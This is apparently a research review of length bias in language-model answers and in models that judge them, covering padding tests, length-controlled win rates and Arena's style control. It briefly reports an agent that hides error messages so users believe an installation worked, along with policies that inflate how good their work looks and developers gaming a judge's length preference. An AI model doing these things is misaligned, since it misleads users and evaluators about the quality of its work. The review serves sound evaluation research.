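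The four models tested for uncertainty were also less certain when they wrote more. For the open models, uncertainty was measured by perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to the words it writes. This supports the comparison with human hesitation, but it does not show that verbosity causes errors, because a hard question can make an answer both longer and wrong. The responses were also very short for a chatbot, so "verbose" often meant a sentence instead of a phrase.

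A reader may take a list of guesses for a correct answer with a few extras. But a rambling reply to a simple question is also a sign that the model doesn't know the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore passed a question to a stronger model whenever a weaker one gave a verbose response. This made verbose responses much rarer and improved the trade-off between cost and accuracy.

### Long reasoning traces

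Wrong answers from reasoning models also tend to be longer, but this is weaker evidence about how length affects readers, because most of the text is a reasoning trace (the model's working) that a user may never see. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that longer outputs on six mathematics benchmarks were more often wrong, especially beyond 10,000 tokens. Outputs that reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens were nearly always wrong because the model had not finished, but the pattern also held for complete outputs.

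The difference in length was larger in models trained with reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate worked solutions. This need not mean that training rewards verbose mistakes, because a program can check the final answer to a math problem, with no reader to persuade. Harder problems lead to both longer attempts and more failures, and the averaging in GRPO can lengthen wrong answers without any judge favoring them.

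Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small test of step-by-step reasoning. They told two models to keep every step under ten tokens, and recall was 11 to 25 points lower when a model broke this rule. Again, this is probably because models write more when they struggle. Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest using length to identify answers that are probably wrong, which would mean length helps reveal mistakes rather than hide them.

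### Whether verbosity is only a nuisance

Verbosity arguably wastes readers' time without hiding mistakes. Padding is easy to notice, and attentive readers tend to dislike it. Wen and colleagues themselves classify the long answers in Singhal and colleagues' experiments as an unintended result of training, but not one that misled people.

In theory, training can also reward verbosity that hides no mistakes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what RLHF rewards when evaluators see only part of what an AI system did. Because evaluators judge by what they believe happened, training maximizes how good the work looks. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a policy that falls short of the true optimum must make its work look better than it is (deceptive inflation), sacrifice some performance to make good work look good (overjustification),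 or do both.

They illustrate this with an AI agent that installs software. In one case the agent hides error messages, so the user assumes that the installation worked. In another it prints overly detailed logs, which a user might find tiresome but which can be a truthful record of a successful installation. A chatbot that explains a correct answer at needless length may be doing something similar.

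A response can also hide mistakes without being verbose. The programs that misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators were hard to read because they lacked structure, and splitting them into named helper functions might have made them longer but easier to check. The false positive rate rose by 18 points even though the 384-token limit prevented the model from writing very long programs. A length penalty would probably not have prevented this increase, and might have made the code even denser.

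Length is more plausibly connected to hidden mistakes in question answering. An invented statistic or a misleading quotation takes up space that a one-line answer doesn't have, so length may matter because it gives a model room to include them. It may also combine with a confident tone, as in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, or an appearance of logic, as in Kabir and colleagues' study.

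*Machine Bullshit* also treats misleading text as a mixture of four techniques: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with selected truths). Empty rhetoric is close to verbosity, but the other three can be brief. Asking models to reason step by step increased empty rhetoric and paltering in particular, though this does not show that either depends on the other.

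Researchers could separate these possibilities by training two policies on the same reward and holding one to the starting model's average length. If people accepted wrong answers from both equally often, extra length would not be contributing. If they accepted fewer from the restricted policy, researchers could remove the filler from the longer answers, keep the evidence, and have new readers judge them. If acceptance then fell, that would suggest the filler itself was contributing. If acceptance stayed the same, the false or selective evidence would be the more likely cause, and shortening answers would help only if it removed that evidence.

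## Length bias in models that judge other models' answers

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to prompt a judge model. In pairwise comparison, the model receives a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. In reference-guided grading, it also receives a correct solution, which helps with math problems. Many judges favor whichever answer comes first, so researchers often ask twice, reversing the order the second time, and treat contradictory verdicts as a tie.

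The judge usually has to explain its verdict. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues give an example in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023), where GPT-4 compares two travel posts about Hawaii. It praises both, then picks the second for being "more detailed" and covering more experiences. This explanation doesn't show whether the extra detail was useful or just made the post longer.

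The simplest measure of length bias is the correlation between length and win rate. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reports a strong correlation in the MT-Bench data for both GPT-4 and human raters, but correlation alone does not prove bias. Comparing the judge's choices with people's choices on the same pairs shows whether the judge favors length more than people do, but this uses people as the standard, and they may be biased too. In a padding test, researchers add words but no content to an answer and ask the judge to compare it with the original. This test comes closest to measuring length bias, as long as the padding really adds no content.

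### Early tests

Zheng and colleagues ran the first well-known padding test. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. A list of five items became a list of ten that made every point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did in 2 (8.7%). All three judges declared a tie when the two answers were identical.

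Repeating a list is a crude form of padding, and Saito and colleagues looked for a bias in more ordinary text. They had a small model write 100 answers to each of three writing prompts and asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of them. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. But the longer answers may have been better, so Saito and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on conversations from HH-RLHF, where people had already chosen between two versions. GPT-4 mostly agreed with people who had chosen the longer version. When they had chosen the shorter one, it often picked the longer one anyway. The researchers turned this into a score:

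bias = P(judge disagrees | person chose the shorter) − P(judge disagrees | person chose the longer)

GPT-4 scored 0.328, meaning it disagreed with people about 33 percentage points more often when they had chosen the shorter version than when they had chosen the longer one. GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

Even an unbiased judge can get a positive score on this measure if the human choices contain mistakes. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, and people choose wrongly 20% of the time. People are then wrong more often when they choose the shorter answer than when they choose the longer one, and a judge that always picks the better answer would score 0.27. In HH-RLHF, however, the chosen answers are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. If the longer answer is better in 55% of pairs, the same judge would score 0.06, so human mistakes probably explain only a small part of GPT-4's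 score.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), GPT-4-Turbo judged debates between models. The debaters' ratings rose as their word limit increased from 100 to 200 to 300, and the judge favored longer arguments over shorter, more truthful ones. But Saito and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-4 gave shorter summaries higher marks for faithfulness and coverage. This effect was much weaker when GPT-4 compared two summaries than when it graded one at a time.

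### Desirability and information mass

Hu and colleagues split the quality that a judge model perceives into desirability (correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity) and information mass, which grows with length. The early version of their paper writes this as a product, which becomes a sum on a logarithmic scale:

perceived quality ∝ desirability × information mass

On this account, extra words help an answer only if they add information, and only if they don't make it less desirable.

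To test desirability, the researchers had GPT-4 write answers of about its ordinary length, each with one of five faults: bias, toxicity, faulty logic, self-contradiction or too much trivia. GPT-4, as judge, preferred its ordinary answers to all five kinds by a wide margin. Answers written to be especially logical or relevant won more than half of their comparisons. Length hardly varied, so it could not explain these differences.

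To see how win rates vary with length, they had GPT-4 answer the 805 AlpacaEval instructions within five different word limits. These answers later served as baselines for AdapAlpaca, a test that compares answers of similar length. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the length-limited answers to its ordinary ones, which averaged 364 words.

| Requested length (words) | Average length (words) | Win rate |
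|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% |

In Hu and colleagues' study, the longest answers did slightly worse than the next longest, although they contained more information by the study's measure. The researchers suggest that very long answers become less consistent. That may be right, but they did not measure desirability separately, so they could attribute any unexpected result to a change in desirability.

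In their human study, GPT-4 showed little sign of favoring length more than people did. It picked both concise and detailed answers over ordinary ones slightly more often than people. Concise answers won against ordinary ones 16.0% of the time with GPT-4 as judge and 10.8% with people. Detailed answers won 65.8% of the time with GPT-4 and 61.6% with people.

GPT-4 usually rejected an answer that consisted of the same text pasted three times, but Llama 3 8B, a weaker and much smaller model, often preferred it.

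### Padding tests on newer judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran padding tests on five judge models from 2024 and 2025. For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer and an expanded version that was supposed to add no new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. The judges could pick either answer or declare a tie. The padding score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. A judge that never declares a tie scores +0.40 if it picks the longer answer 70% of the time.

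Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length and checked whether each judge preferred the complete version. The table gives both results and the padding score when the judge had to analyze the answers step by step before its verdict. The last padding column is for a combined method, which adds a rubric to the step-by-step analysis and compares the answers in both orders.

| Judge | Padding score, basic prompt | Step by step | Combined method | Preferred the complete answer (basic prompt) |
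|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the basic prompt, Llama, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the longer answer, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter one. But with only 50 pairs, chance could shift a score by up to about 0.27 in either direction. The preferences of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be due to chance, that of Gemini 2.5 Flash is borderline, and Claude may have no preference.

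The truncation test provides little information about the judges that favored padding, because a judge that only counted words would pass it perfectly. It is more informative about GPT-4o and Claude, which recognized the complete answers without favoring the padded ones. This suggests that they responded to content.

In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, so in those cases a preference for the longer answer was a preference for the original. No human judged the expansions, and a 64-word answer to a coding question may well benefit from some elaboration, so part of the positive scores could reflect a reasonable preference.

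Formatting mattered more than length for four of the five judges. When judges saw the same content in two versions, one in plain prose and one with headings, bullet points and bold text, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in favor of the formatted version was +0.76 and Claude's was +0.68. Long answers often have more formatting, so some apparent length bias in ordinary comparisons may be a preference for formatting.

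### Comparing judges with people in seven languages

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judge models with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The annotators judged each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and spent an average of 12 minutes per pair. Averaged over languages and criteria, the judges favored the longer answer 64.9% of the time, and the annotators favored it 60.2% of the time. Ten of the twelve judges favored it more often than the annotators did. The table gives the difference between each judge and the annotators in percentage points, for all seven languages and for three of them.

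| Judge | All languages | English | Spanish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +11.3 | +14.5 | +16.7 | +7.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +9.9 | +10.8 | +13.2 | +3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +8.9 | +14.2 | +12.3 | +3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +6.8 | +11.1 | +8.6 | +0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.6 | +9.4 | +11.0 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +6.2 | +10.4 | +10.0 | −9.8 |
| GPT-5 | +3.7 | −4.4 | +12.4 | +0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.8 | +4.8 | +8.3 | −2.4 |
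| Qwen3 32B | +2.2 | +3.3 | +4.9 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.8 | +10.3 | +5.0 | −14.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | +5.0 | +3.8 | −11.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | −2.0 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −11.5 |

The small models at the bottom of the table look the least biased mostly because they were poor judges. A judge that picked at random would favor the longer answer 50% of the time, about 10 points less often than people did. So would a judge that always picked the first answer, because the researchers averaged over both orders. Qwen2.5 7B often did this, picking whichever answer came first in both orders 46% of the time. The effect is strongest in Hindi, where people favored the longer answer 77% of the time, so a random judge would score −27.

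Ties also affect the comparison, because each one counts as half a choice for each answer. Suppose people favor the longer answer in 30% of pairs and the shorter one in 20%, and call the rest ties. Their share for the longer answer is 55%. A judge that favors longer answers in the same 3-to-2 ratio but never declares a tie would have a share of 60%, so it would look more biased than people even though it isn't. The judges did declare ties far less often than people did. On overall quality, where people seldom declared ties, the average gap was only 3.2 points.

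That smaller gap still depended on how much the two answers differed in length. It was close to zero (−0.2 points) when they differed by less than 25%, and 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. When people saw no difference but a judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 69% of the time. Both results suggest most of these judges favor length somewhat more than people do. Mikhailov and colleagues caution, however, that content varied along with length, so their results don't isolate the effect of verbosity. Also, only one person annotated each pair, though a second person reviewed the verdict.

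The gap also varied by type of judgment, from 1.4 points for relevance to 6.5 for naturalness. The differences between languages are harder to interpret because the English part included other tasks and older models' answers, and the Spanish part had only 86 pairs.

### Judges that reason before grading

In Soumik's tests, reasoning before the verdict seemed to make judges more susceptible to padding, although one might expect the opposite. Step-by-step analysis raised the padding scores of four judges and left Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged. The combined method lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score but raised those of the other four. Judging in both orders, without the other changes, had smaller and inconsistent effects. None of the methods reduced the preference for longer answers across all the judges.

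The combined method made some judges agree with people more often. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, agreement rose from 58% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 63.5% to 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 65% to 69.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. Those three judges also favored longer answers more strongly in the padding test. These results are compatible because people also tended to prefer the longer answers in MT-Bench. A developer who chooses a prompt only because it raises agreement with people may therefore end up with a judge that favors length more.

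*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favorable conclusion about reasoning. The researchers used pairs of answers in which one was verifiably better and had another model pad the worse one. Qwen3-4B, a small judge model, scored 83.5 when it reasoned first and 73.9 when it did not.

This result may be due more to better judgment in general than to resistance to length. The paper calls the score "accuracy" in one place and "consistency" in another. If it is accuracy, reasoning gave much of the advantage even without padding. On difficult chat questions with unpadded answers, the model picked the better answer 78.8% of the time with reasoning and 60.1% without. With padding, the figures were 71.9% and 59.5%. The comparison is rough because the padded test used only some of the questions, but it gives no sign that padding affected the model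 less when it used reasoning.

The two studies also used different kinds of answer pairs. In Jayarao and colleagues' test, one answer was worse, and a judge that worked through the problem could discover why. Soumik paired answers that were supposed to be equally good, so a judge looking for a reason to prefer one may settle on the extra detail in the longer answer. This is a guess, but it fits both results. The kind of reasoning may matter too, because Qwen3 has a built-in reasoning mode, whereas Soumik added an instruction to the prompt.

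### Translation metrics that penalize length

Automatic judges of translations tend to give longer texts lower scores. *Penalizing Length* tested four quality estimation metrics, which score a translation against the original text without using a correct translation for comparison. Two, MetricX-24 and CometKiwi, are models trained on human ratings. The other two are Gemini 2.5 models prompted to identify errors and rate their severity.

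The researchers took professional translations from English into ten languages, which they assumed to be free of errors. They scored the first segment of each document (one or two sentences), then the first two segments together, and so on up to five. Scores fell with every metric and in every language. From one segment to five, they fell by 4.0 to 8.0 points out of 100 for MetricX-24, 1.5 to 5.6 for CometKiwi, and 1.7 to 8.5 for the Gemini judges. On this scale, a minor error lowers a score by 4 points.

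Some of the decline could be legitimate, since even professional translations contain some flaws and a longer text is likely to contain more. If each of the four added segments had an 11% chance of containing a minor error, the score should fall by about 1.7 points. But a fall of 8.5 points would require a minor error in more than half of them, which is implausible for carefully edited translations.

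A second experiment kept the source text the same and varied only the length of the translation. The researchers generated rephrased translations and kept pairs that two bilingual raters considered equally good. They tested only MetricX-24 and CometKiwi, which scored the shorter version higher between 50.4% and 60.4% of the time on average, depending on the metric and the direction of translation. The results varied widely by language. CometKiwi scored the shorter version higher 76% of the time from Japanese into English, but only 42% of the time from English into German.

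The researchers trace the bias in MetricX-24 to its training data, which contains few long translations without errors. The metric therefore learned to associate length with errors. Larger versions were no less biased, but training on error density instead of total errors largely corrected the problem.

That explanation does not apply to the Gemini judges, which were not trained specifically to rate translations. Their prompt is a more likely cause. When a text is longer, a judge told to list errors has more chances to flag one that isn't there, while a judge told to pick the more helpful answer has more chances to find something helpful.

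Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favored longer answers in Soumik's padding test, favored them only slightly more than people did in *PRIMEAPE*, and marked down longer translations even though the added text was all correct. The direction and size of length bias thus depend on the judge, the task and the prompt. Developers need to test a judge with the prompt they plan to use, on the kind of answers it will grade.

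## Length-controlled win rates

Developers who can't find an unbiased judge can use a biased one and correct its verdicts afterwards. The best-known correction is Length-Controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. It estimates how often the judge would have preferred a model's answers if they had been as long as the baseline's. The estimate comes from a statistical model of the judge's existing verdicts, so the judge doesn't have to repeat any comparisons.

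AlpacaEval originally did not adjust for length, because people in its data preferred longer responses much as the model judge did. After it became a public leaderboard, it turned out that developers could exploit the judge's preference much further than would probably have worked with people.

### How the correction works

For each instruction x, a logistic regression predicts the probability that the judge prefers the answer of the tested model m to that of the baseline b:

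P(judge prefers m) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

As before, σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry model. The sum inside it has three terms:

- The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline.
- The length term depends on d, the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's. Dividing by s, the standard deviation of d, puts the gap on a common scale. The function tanh is nearly a straight line around zero but levels off at 1 and −1, so each extra word matters less as the gap widens. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model.
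- The instruction term allows for the baseline being better at some tasks than others. The number γ_x describes how difficult instruction x is for the baseline, and the ψ values describe how much that difficulty affects each model's results.

Dubois and colleagues calculate the corrected score in three steps.

1. They fit one regression to the verdicts on all the models together, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at 1, and keep only the difficulty γ_x of each of the 805 instructions.
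2. For each model separately, they choose the values of θ, φ and ψ that best predict the judge's verdicts on its answers. Because they fit each model on its own, adding a new model to the leaderboard does not change the old scores.
3. They set the length term to zero, calculate the predicted probability for every instruction, and average the results:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

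Suppose a model has a model term of −0.2 and a length coefficient of 0.8, its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the instruction term is zero. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. The sum is 0.41, and σ(0.41) gives a raw win rate of about 60%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.2 and the win rate is 45%, so the correction puts the model slightly behind the baseline. Doubling the gap in length would raise the raw win rate only to 64%, and tripling it would add less than one point to that.

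The corrected score still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself gets exactly 50%, and swapping the model with the baseline turns a score of 45% into 55%. The same approach works for other biases, such as a preference for lists, if the regression includes a term for each.

### Results on models from 2024 and earlier

Dubois and colleagues asked six models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers. All six are now far behind the best models, but the results show how well the correction works. The table gives win rates in percent.

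| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Ordinary: raw | Ordinary: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
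| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

With one sentence added to the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate was 22.9% when asked for concise answers and 64.3% when asked for detailed ones. The length-controlled win rates were closer together, at 41.9% and 51.6%. GPT-4 Turbo was also the baseline, so its ordinary answers score 50% by definition. If the prompts had changed only length, a perfect correction would have given the concise and detailed answers 50% as well. The correction removed about 70% of the shift for concise answers and 90% for detailed ones. The remaining shift is not necessarily an error, since the concise answers may have left out something useful.

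The other rows are less impressive. Mixtral's controlled score hardly moved, but Claude 2.1 still scored 12 points higher with detailed answers than with concise ones, compared with 15 points higher on the raw score. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the difference grew from 5.4 points to 6.2. Comparing points is a little unfair, because the correction raised these models' scores and higher scores can vary more. A model's score varied across the three prompts by about 25% of its average before the correction and 10% after it.

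The correction also reordered the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were 44% shorter than the baseline's, rose 20 places. Open models trained with RLHF fell the most. One, built on Mistral, wrote answers 28% longer than the baseline's and fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's length bias, since their developers may have been optimizing for AlpacaEval.

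Controlling win rates for length raised their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. With so few models, the improvement is not quite statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07).

### The guard against truncation

A developer could exploit a simple version of the regression by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters and leaving intact only those that clearly beat the baseline at about the same length. The cut answers lose and the intact ones win, so length predicts the outcome almost perfectly. The regression then attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would nearly always win if the lengths were equal.

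Dubois and colleagues tried this with answers by GPT-4. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. They therefore added a small penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first and only the remainder to length. This lowered the length-controlled win rate of the manipulated answers to 12.2% and had no noticeable effect on the scores of other models.

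The guard against gaming is only partial, since the controlled score of 12.2% is still more than three times the raw score. Truncation would still have been a poor strategy here, because the unaltered versions of GPT-4 near the top of the leaderboard had controlled scores of 30% or more.

Dubois and colleagues also compared their method with two simpler ones that users of AlpacaEval had suggested. The length-balanced win rate averages the model's win rate when its answers are longer than the baseline's and its win rate when they are shorter. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

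| Score | Points gained by truncation | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation across the three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.0 | 0.94 | 26% |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 0.98 | 10% |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 0.96 | 15% |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 0.95 | 15% |

The length-balanced score is easy to manipulate because it gives equal weight to answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, however few are in either group. After truncation, the few longer answers are nearly all winners. The length-normalized score resists truncation best, but it lacks the convenient properties of a win rate.

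### AdapAlpaca: comparing answers of similar length

Another approach is to make the lengths similar before the judge compares the answers. Hu and colleagues, who attribute the judge's preference for longer answers to the information those answers contain, built AdapAlpaca to do this. Its references are answers that GPT-4 wrote to fit five length bands, each 200 words wide, from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge compares the tested model's answer with the reference from the same band, so a 500-word answer competes with a reference of 400 to 600 words.

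Hu and colleagues argue that this is more reliable than a correction after the fact. As evidence, they compared the judge's scores with their human raters' choices for three sets of GPT-4 answers. One prompt asked for concise answers, one for detailed answers, and one for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical. The table shows how often each set beat GPT-4's ordinary answers.

| Prompt | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled |
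|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The controlled score for concise answers is 24 points above the human figure, which Hu and colleagues consider a serious misalignment. But this comparison is unfair, because the controlled score estimates what the judge would choose at equal lengths, whereas these people chose between answers of unequal lengths. A fairer comparison is with people's choices when the reference answers had similar lengths. Concise answers then won 29.6% of the time and answers to the third prompt 58.9%. The controlled scores differ from these figures by about 6 and 10 points, and by less for the detailed answers, which is a real weakness but a much smaller one than the 24-point gap suggests.

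AdapAlpaca, which compares responses with references of similar length, did better on the same test. The judge's win rates differed from people's by about one point on average, compared with three to five points for the raw scores.

Hu and colleagues also used AdapAlpaca to study whether DPO, which trains a model directly on preference data, improves answers or just makes them longer. They tested three sizes of TÜLU 2, an open model, with and without DPO. DPO added between 79 and 84 words to the average answer. Across the three sizes, it raised the raw win rate by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points, and the AdapAlpaca win rate by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. So 68% to 84% of the raw gain remained when answers were compared with references of similar length.

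However, the bands are too wide to remove the effect of length completely. Reference answers average 146 words in the 0–200 band and 355 in the 200–400 band, so an answer of 190 words is usually compared with a shorter reference, and one of 210 words with a much longer one. The TÜLU 2 answers averaged close to 200 words before DPO and about 275 after it, so many of them probably moved from the first band to the second.

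A reference that GPT-4 has lengthened or shortened to fit a band may also be worse than its natural answer, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. If a model answers a yes-or-no question in 900 words, AdapAlpaca compares that answer with a reference that is just as long, which hides the verbosity a reader would object to. A length-controlled win rate can also hide it, because it leaves out any penalty the judge imposed for excessive length.

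### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena applies a similar regression to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that ran the site at the time, introduced the method as "style control". Style control adds four features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model behind the ordinary scores:

P(A wins) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ )

The β values are the models' strengths, which the site converts into ratings. The z values compare the two answers in length, lists, headers and bold text, and the γ coefficients are the weights of these features in the votes. Each comparison is relative. For length, z₁ is a rescaled version of

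(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

A 20-token difference gives 0.02 before rescaling when the answers are 500 and 520 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 20 and 40 tokens long.

AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model, whereas style control uses a single coefficient for all models. The shared coefficient is estimated from far more votes, but it applies the same length discount whether a model's long answers contain useful detail or padding.

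| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the strongest effect of the four features, with a coefficient of 0.249. If one unit of the rescaled feature is one standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56% of the time when the models are equally strong and the formatting is the same.

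The coefficients also help separate the effects of length and formatting. Adding length to the regression cut the coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031, so most of the apparent preference for lists arose because lists appear in longer answers. Adding formatting barely changed the coefficient for length. Arena voters thus seem to differ from the judge models in Soumik's tests, most of which responded more to formatting than to length.

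These modest coefficients changed the ranking considerably. The table shows selected models' overall ranks in August 2024, when several models could share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
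| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2 mini and GPT-4o mini, two small models that had ranked alongside much larger ones, fell the most. On a set of harder prompts, style control moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second place to a tie for first and Claude 3 Opus from 14th to seventh. When many models have similar scores, a small change in score can move a model several places, but a fall of 12 places is hard to explain that way.

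Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a newer leaderboard. Users of a chat application occasionally choose between two anonymous answers in the middle of a conversation. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, while Claude Opus 4.1 rose from second to a tie for first.

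Scale AI also controls for loading time, because users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. The company suspects that users associate a longer wait with more careful thought. It warns that factors missing from the regression could explain both the preference for slower answers and the preference for longer ones.

### Which controls are still in use

As of 2026, Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Its *FAQ* describes the additional style features as part of its rating system. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, an independent tracker, lists the style-controlled version as the default for text. It put Gemini 4 Carbon first in the ranking of October 28, 2026.

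Since 2024, Chen, Chiang and colleagues have extended the method to emojis and emotional tone (*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*). According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added two more corrections in May 2026, when it began counting votes from conversations that users had started with a single model. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage a model has when its developer also made the model that wrote the earlier replies.

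The size of style effects seems to depend more on the type of task than on the date. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found the coefficients fairly stable over time in ordinary chat. But in August 2025, Arena made the uncorrected ranking the default for answers that use web search, because style affected those votes differently. A coefficient estimated on chat would have given the wrong correction for those votes.

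AlpacaEval is less useful for testing current models than older ones, even with its correction for length. Its baseline is a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, and a win rate stops distinguishing between models once they all beat the baseline nearly every time. Some newer tests grade answers against rubrics instead, and one of them, HealthBench, also adjusts for length.

### Objections to regression control

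Length may reflect real quality. In the worked example, the correction removed the full 0.61 that the length term added to the model's score. If half of that came from useful detail, the fair sum would be about 0.1 instead of −0.2, and the fair win rate would be about 53% instead of 45%, making the model slightly better than the baseline instead of slightly worse. The verdicts don't show how much of the length term came from useful detail. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where setting out the steps makes an answer both longer and better. It describes its analysis as observational and says that randomized trials would be needed to establish the effect of length.

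The instruction term only partly solves this problem because it assigns each task a single difficulty, which cannot capture all the ways a model's strengths vary. If a model writes longer answers on the subjects it knows best, the regression may attribute some of the benefit of that knowledge to length.

Length control is also difficult when the data contain few answers of equal length. Suppose a model's answers are nearly always two to four standard deviations longer than the baseline's. Over that range, tanh rises only from 0.96 to almost 1, so the length term is practically constant and its effect can't be distinguished from a constant advantage in quality. The penalty on φ then tends to shift the advantage to the model term, so a model that is always verbose could keep much of its undeserved score. Style control partly avoids this by estimating the length coefficient from votes on all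 models, but this assumes that length affects every model's results equally.

Even with plenty of data, a length-controlled win rate describes hypothetical answers. A model that normally writes 150 words might not write a good 350-word answer. In the biographies that Zhao and colleagues collected, accuracy declined as the requested length grew. Someone choosing a chatbot will receive its actual answers, so the raw win rate may better predict their satisfaction, provided that users judge the answers as the raters did.

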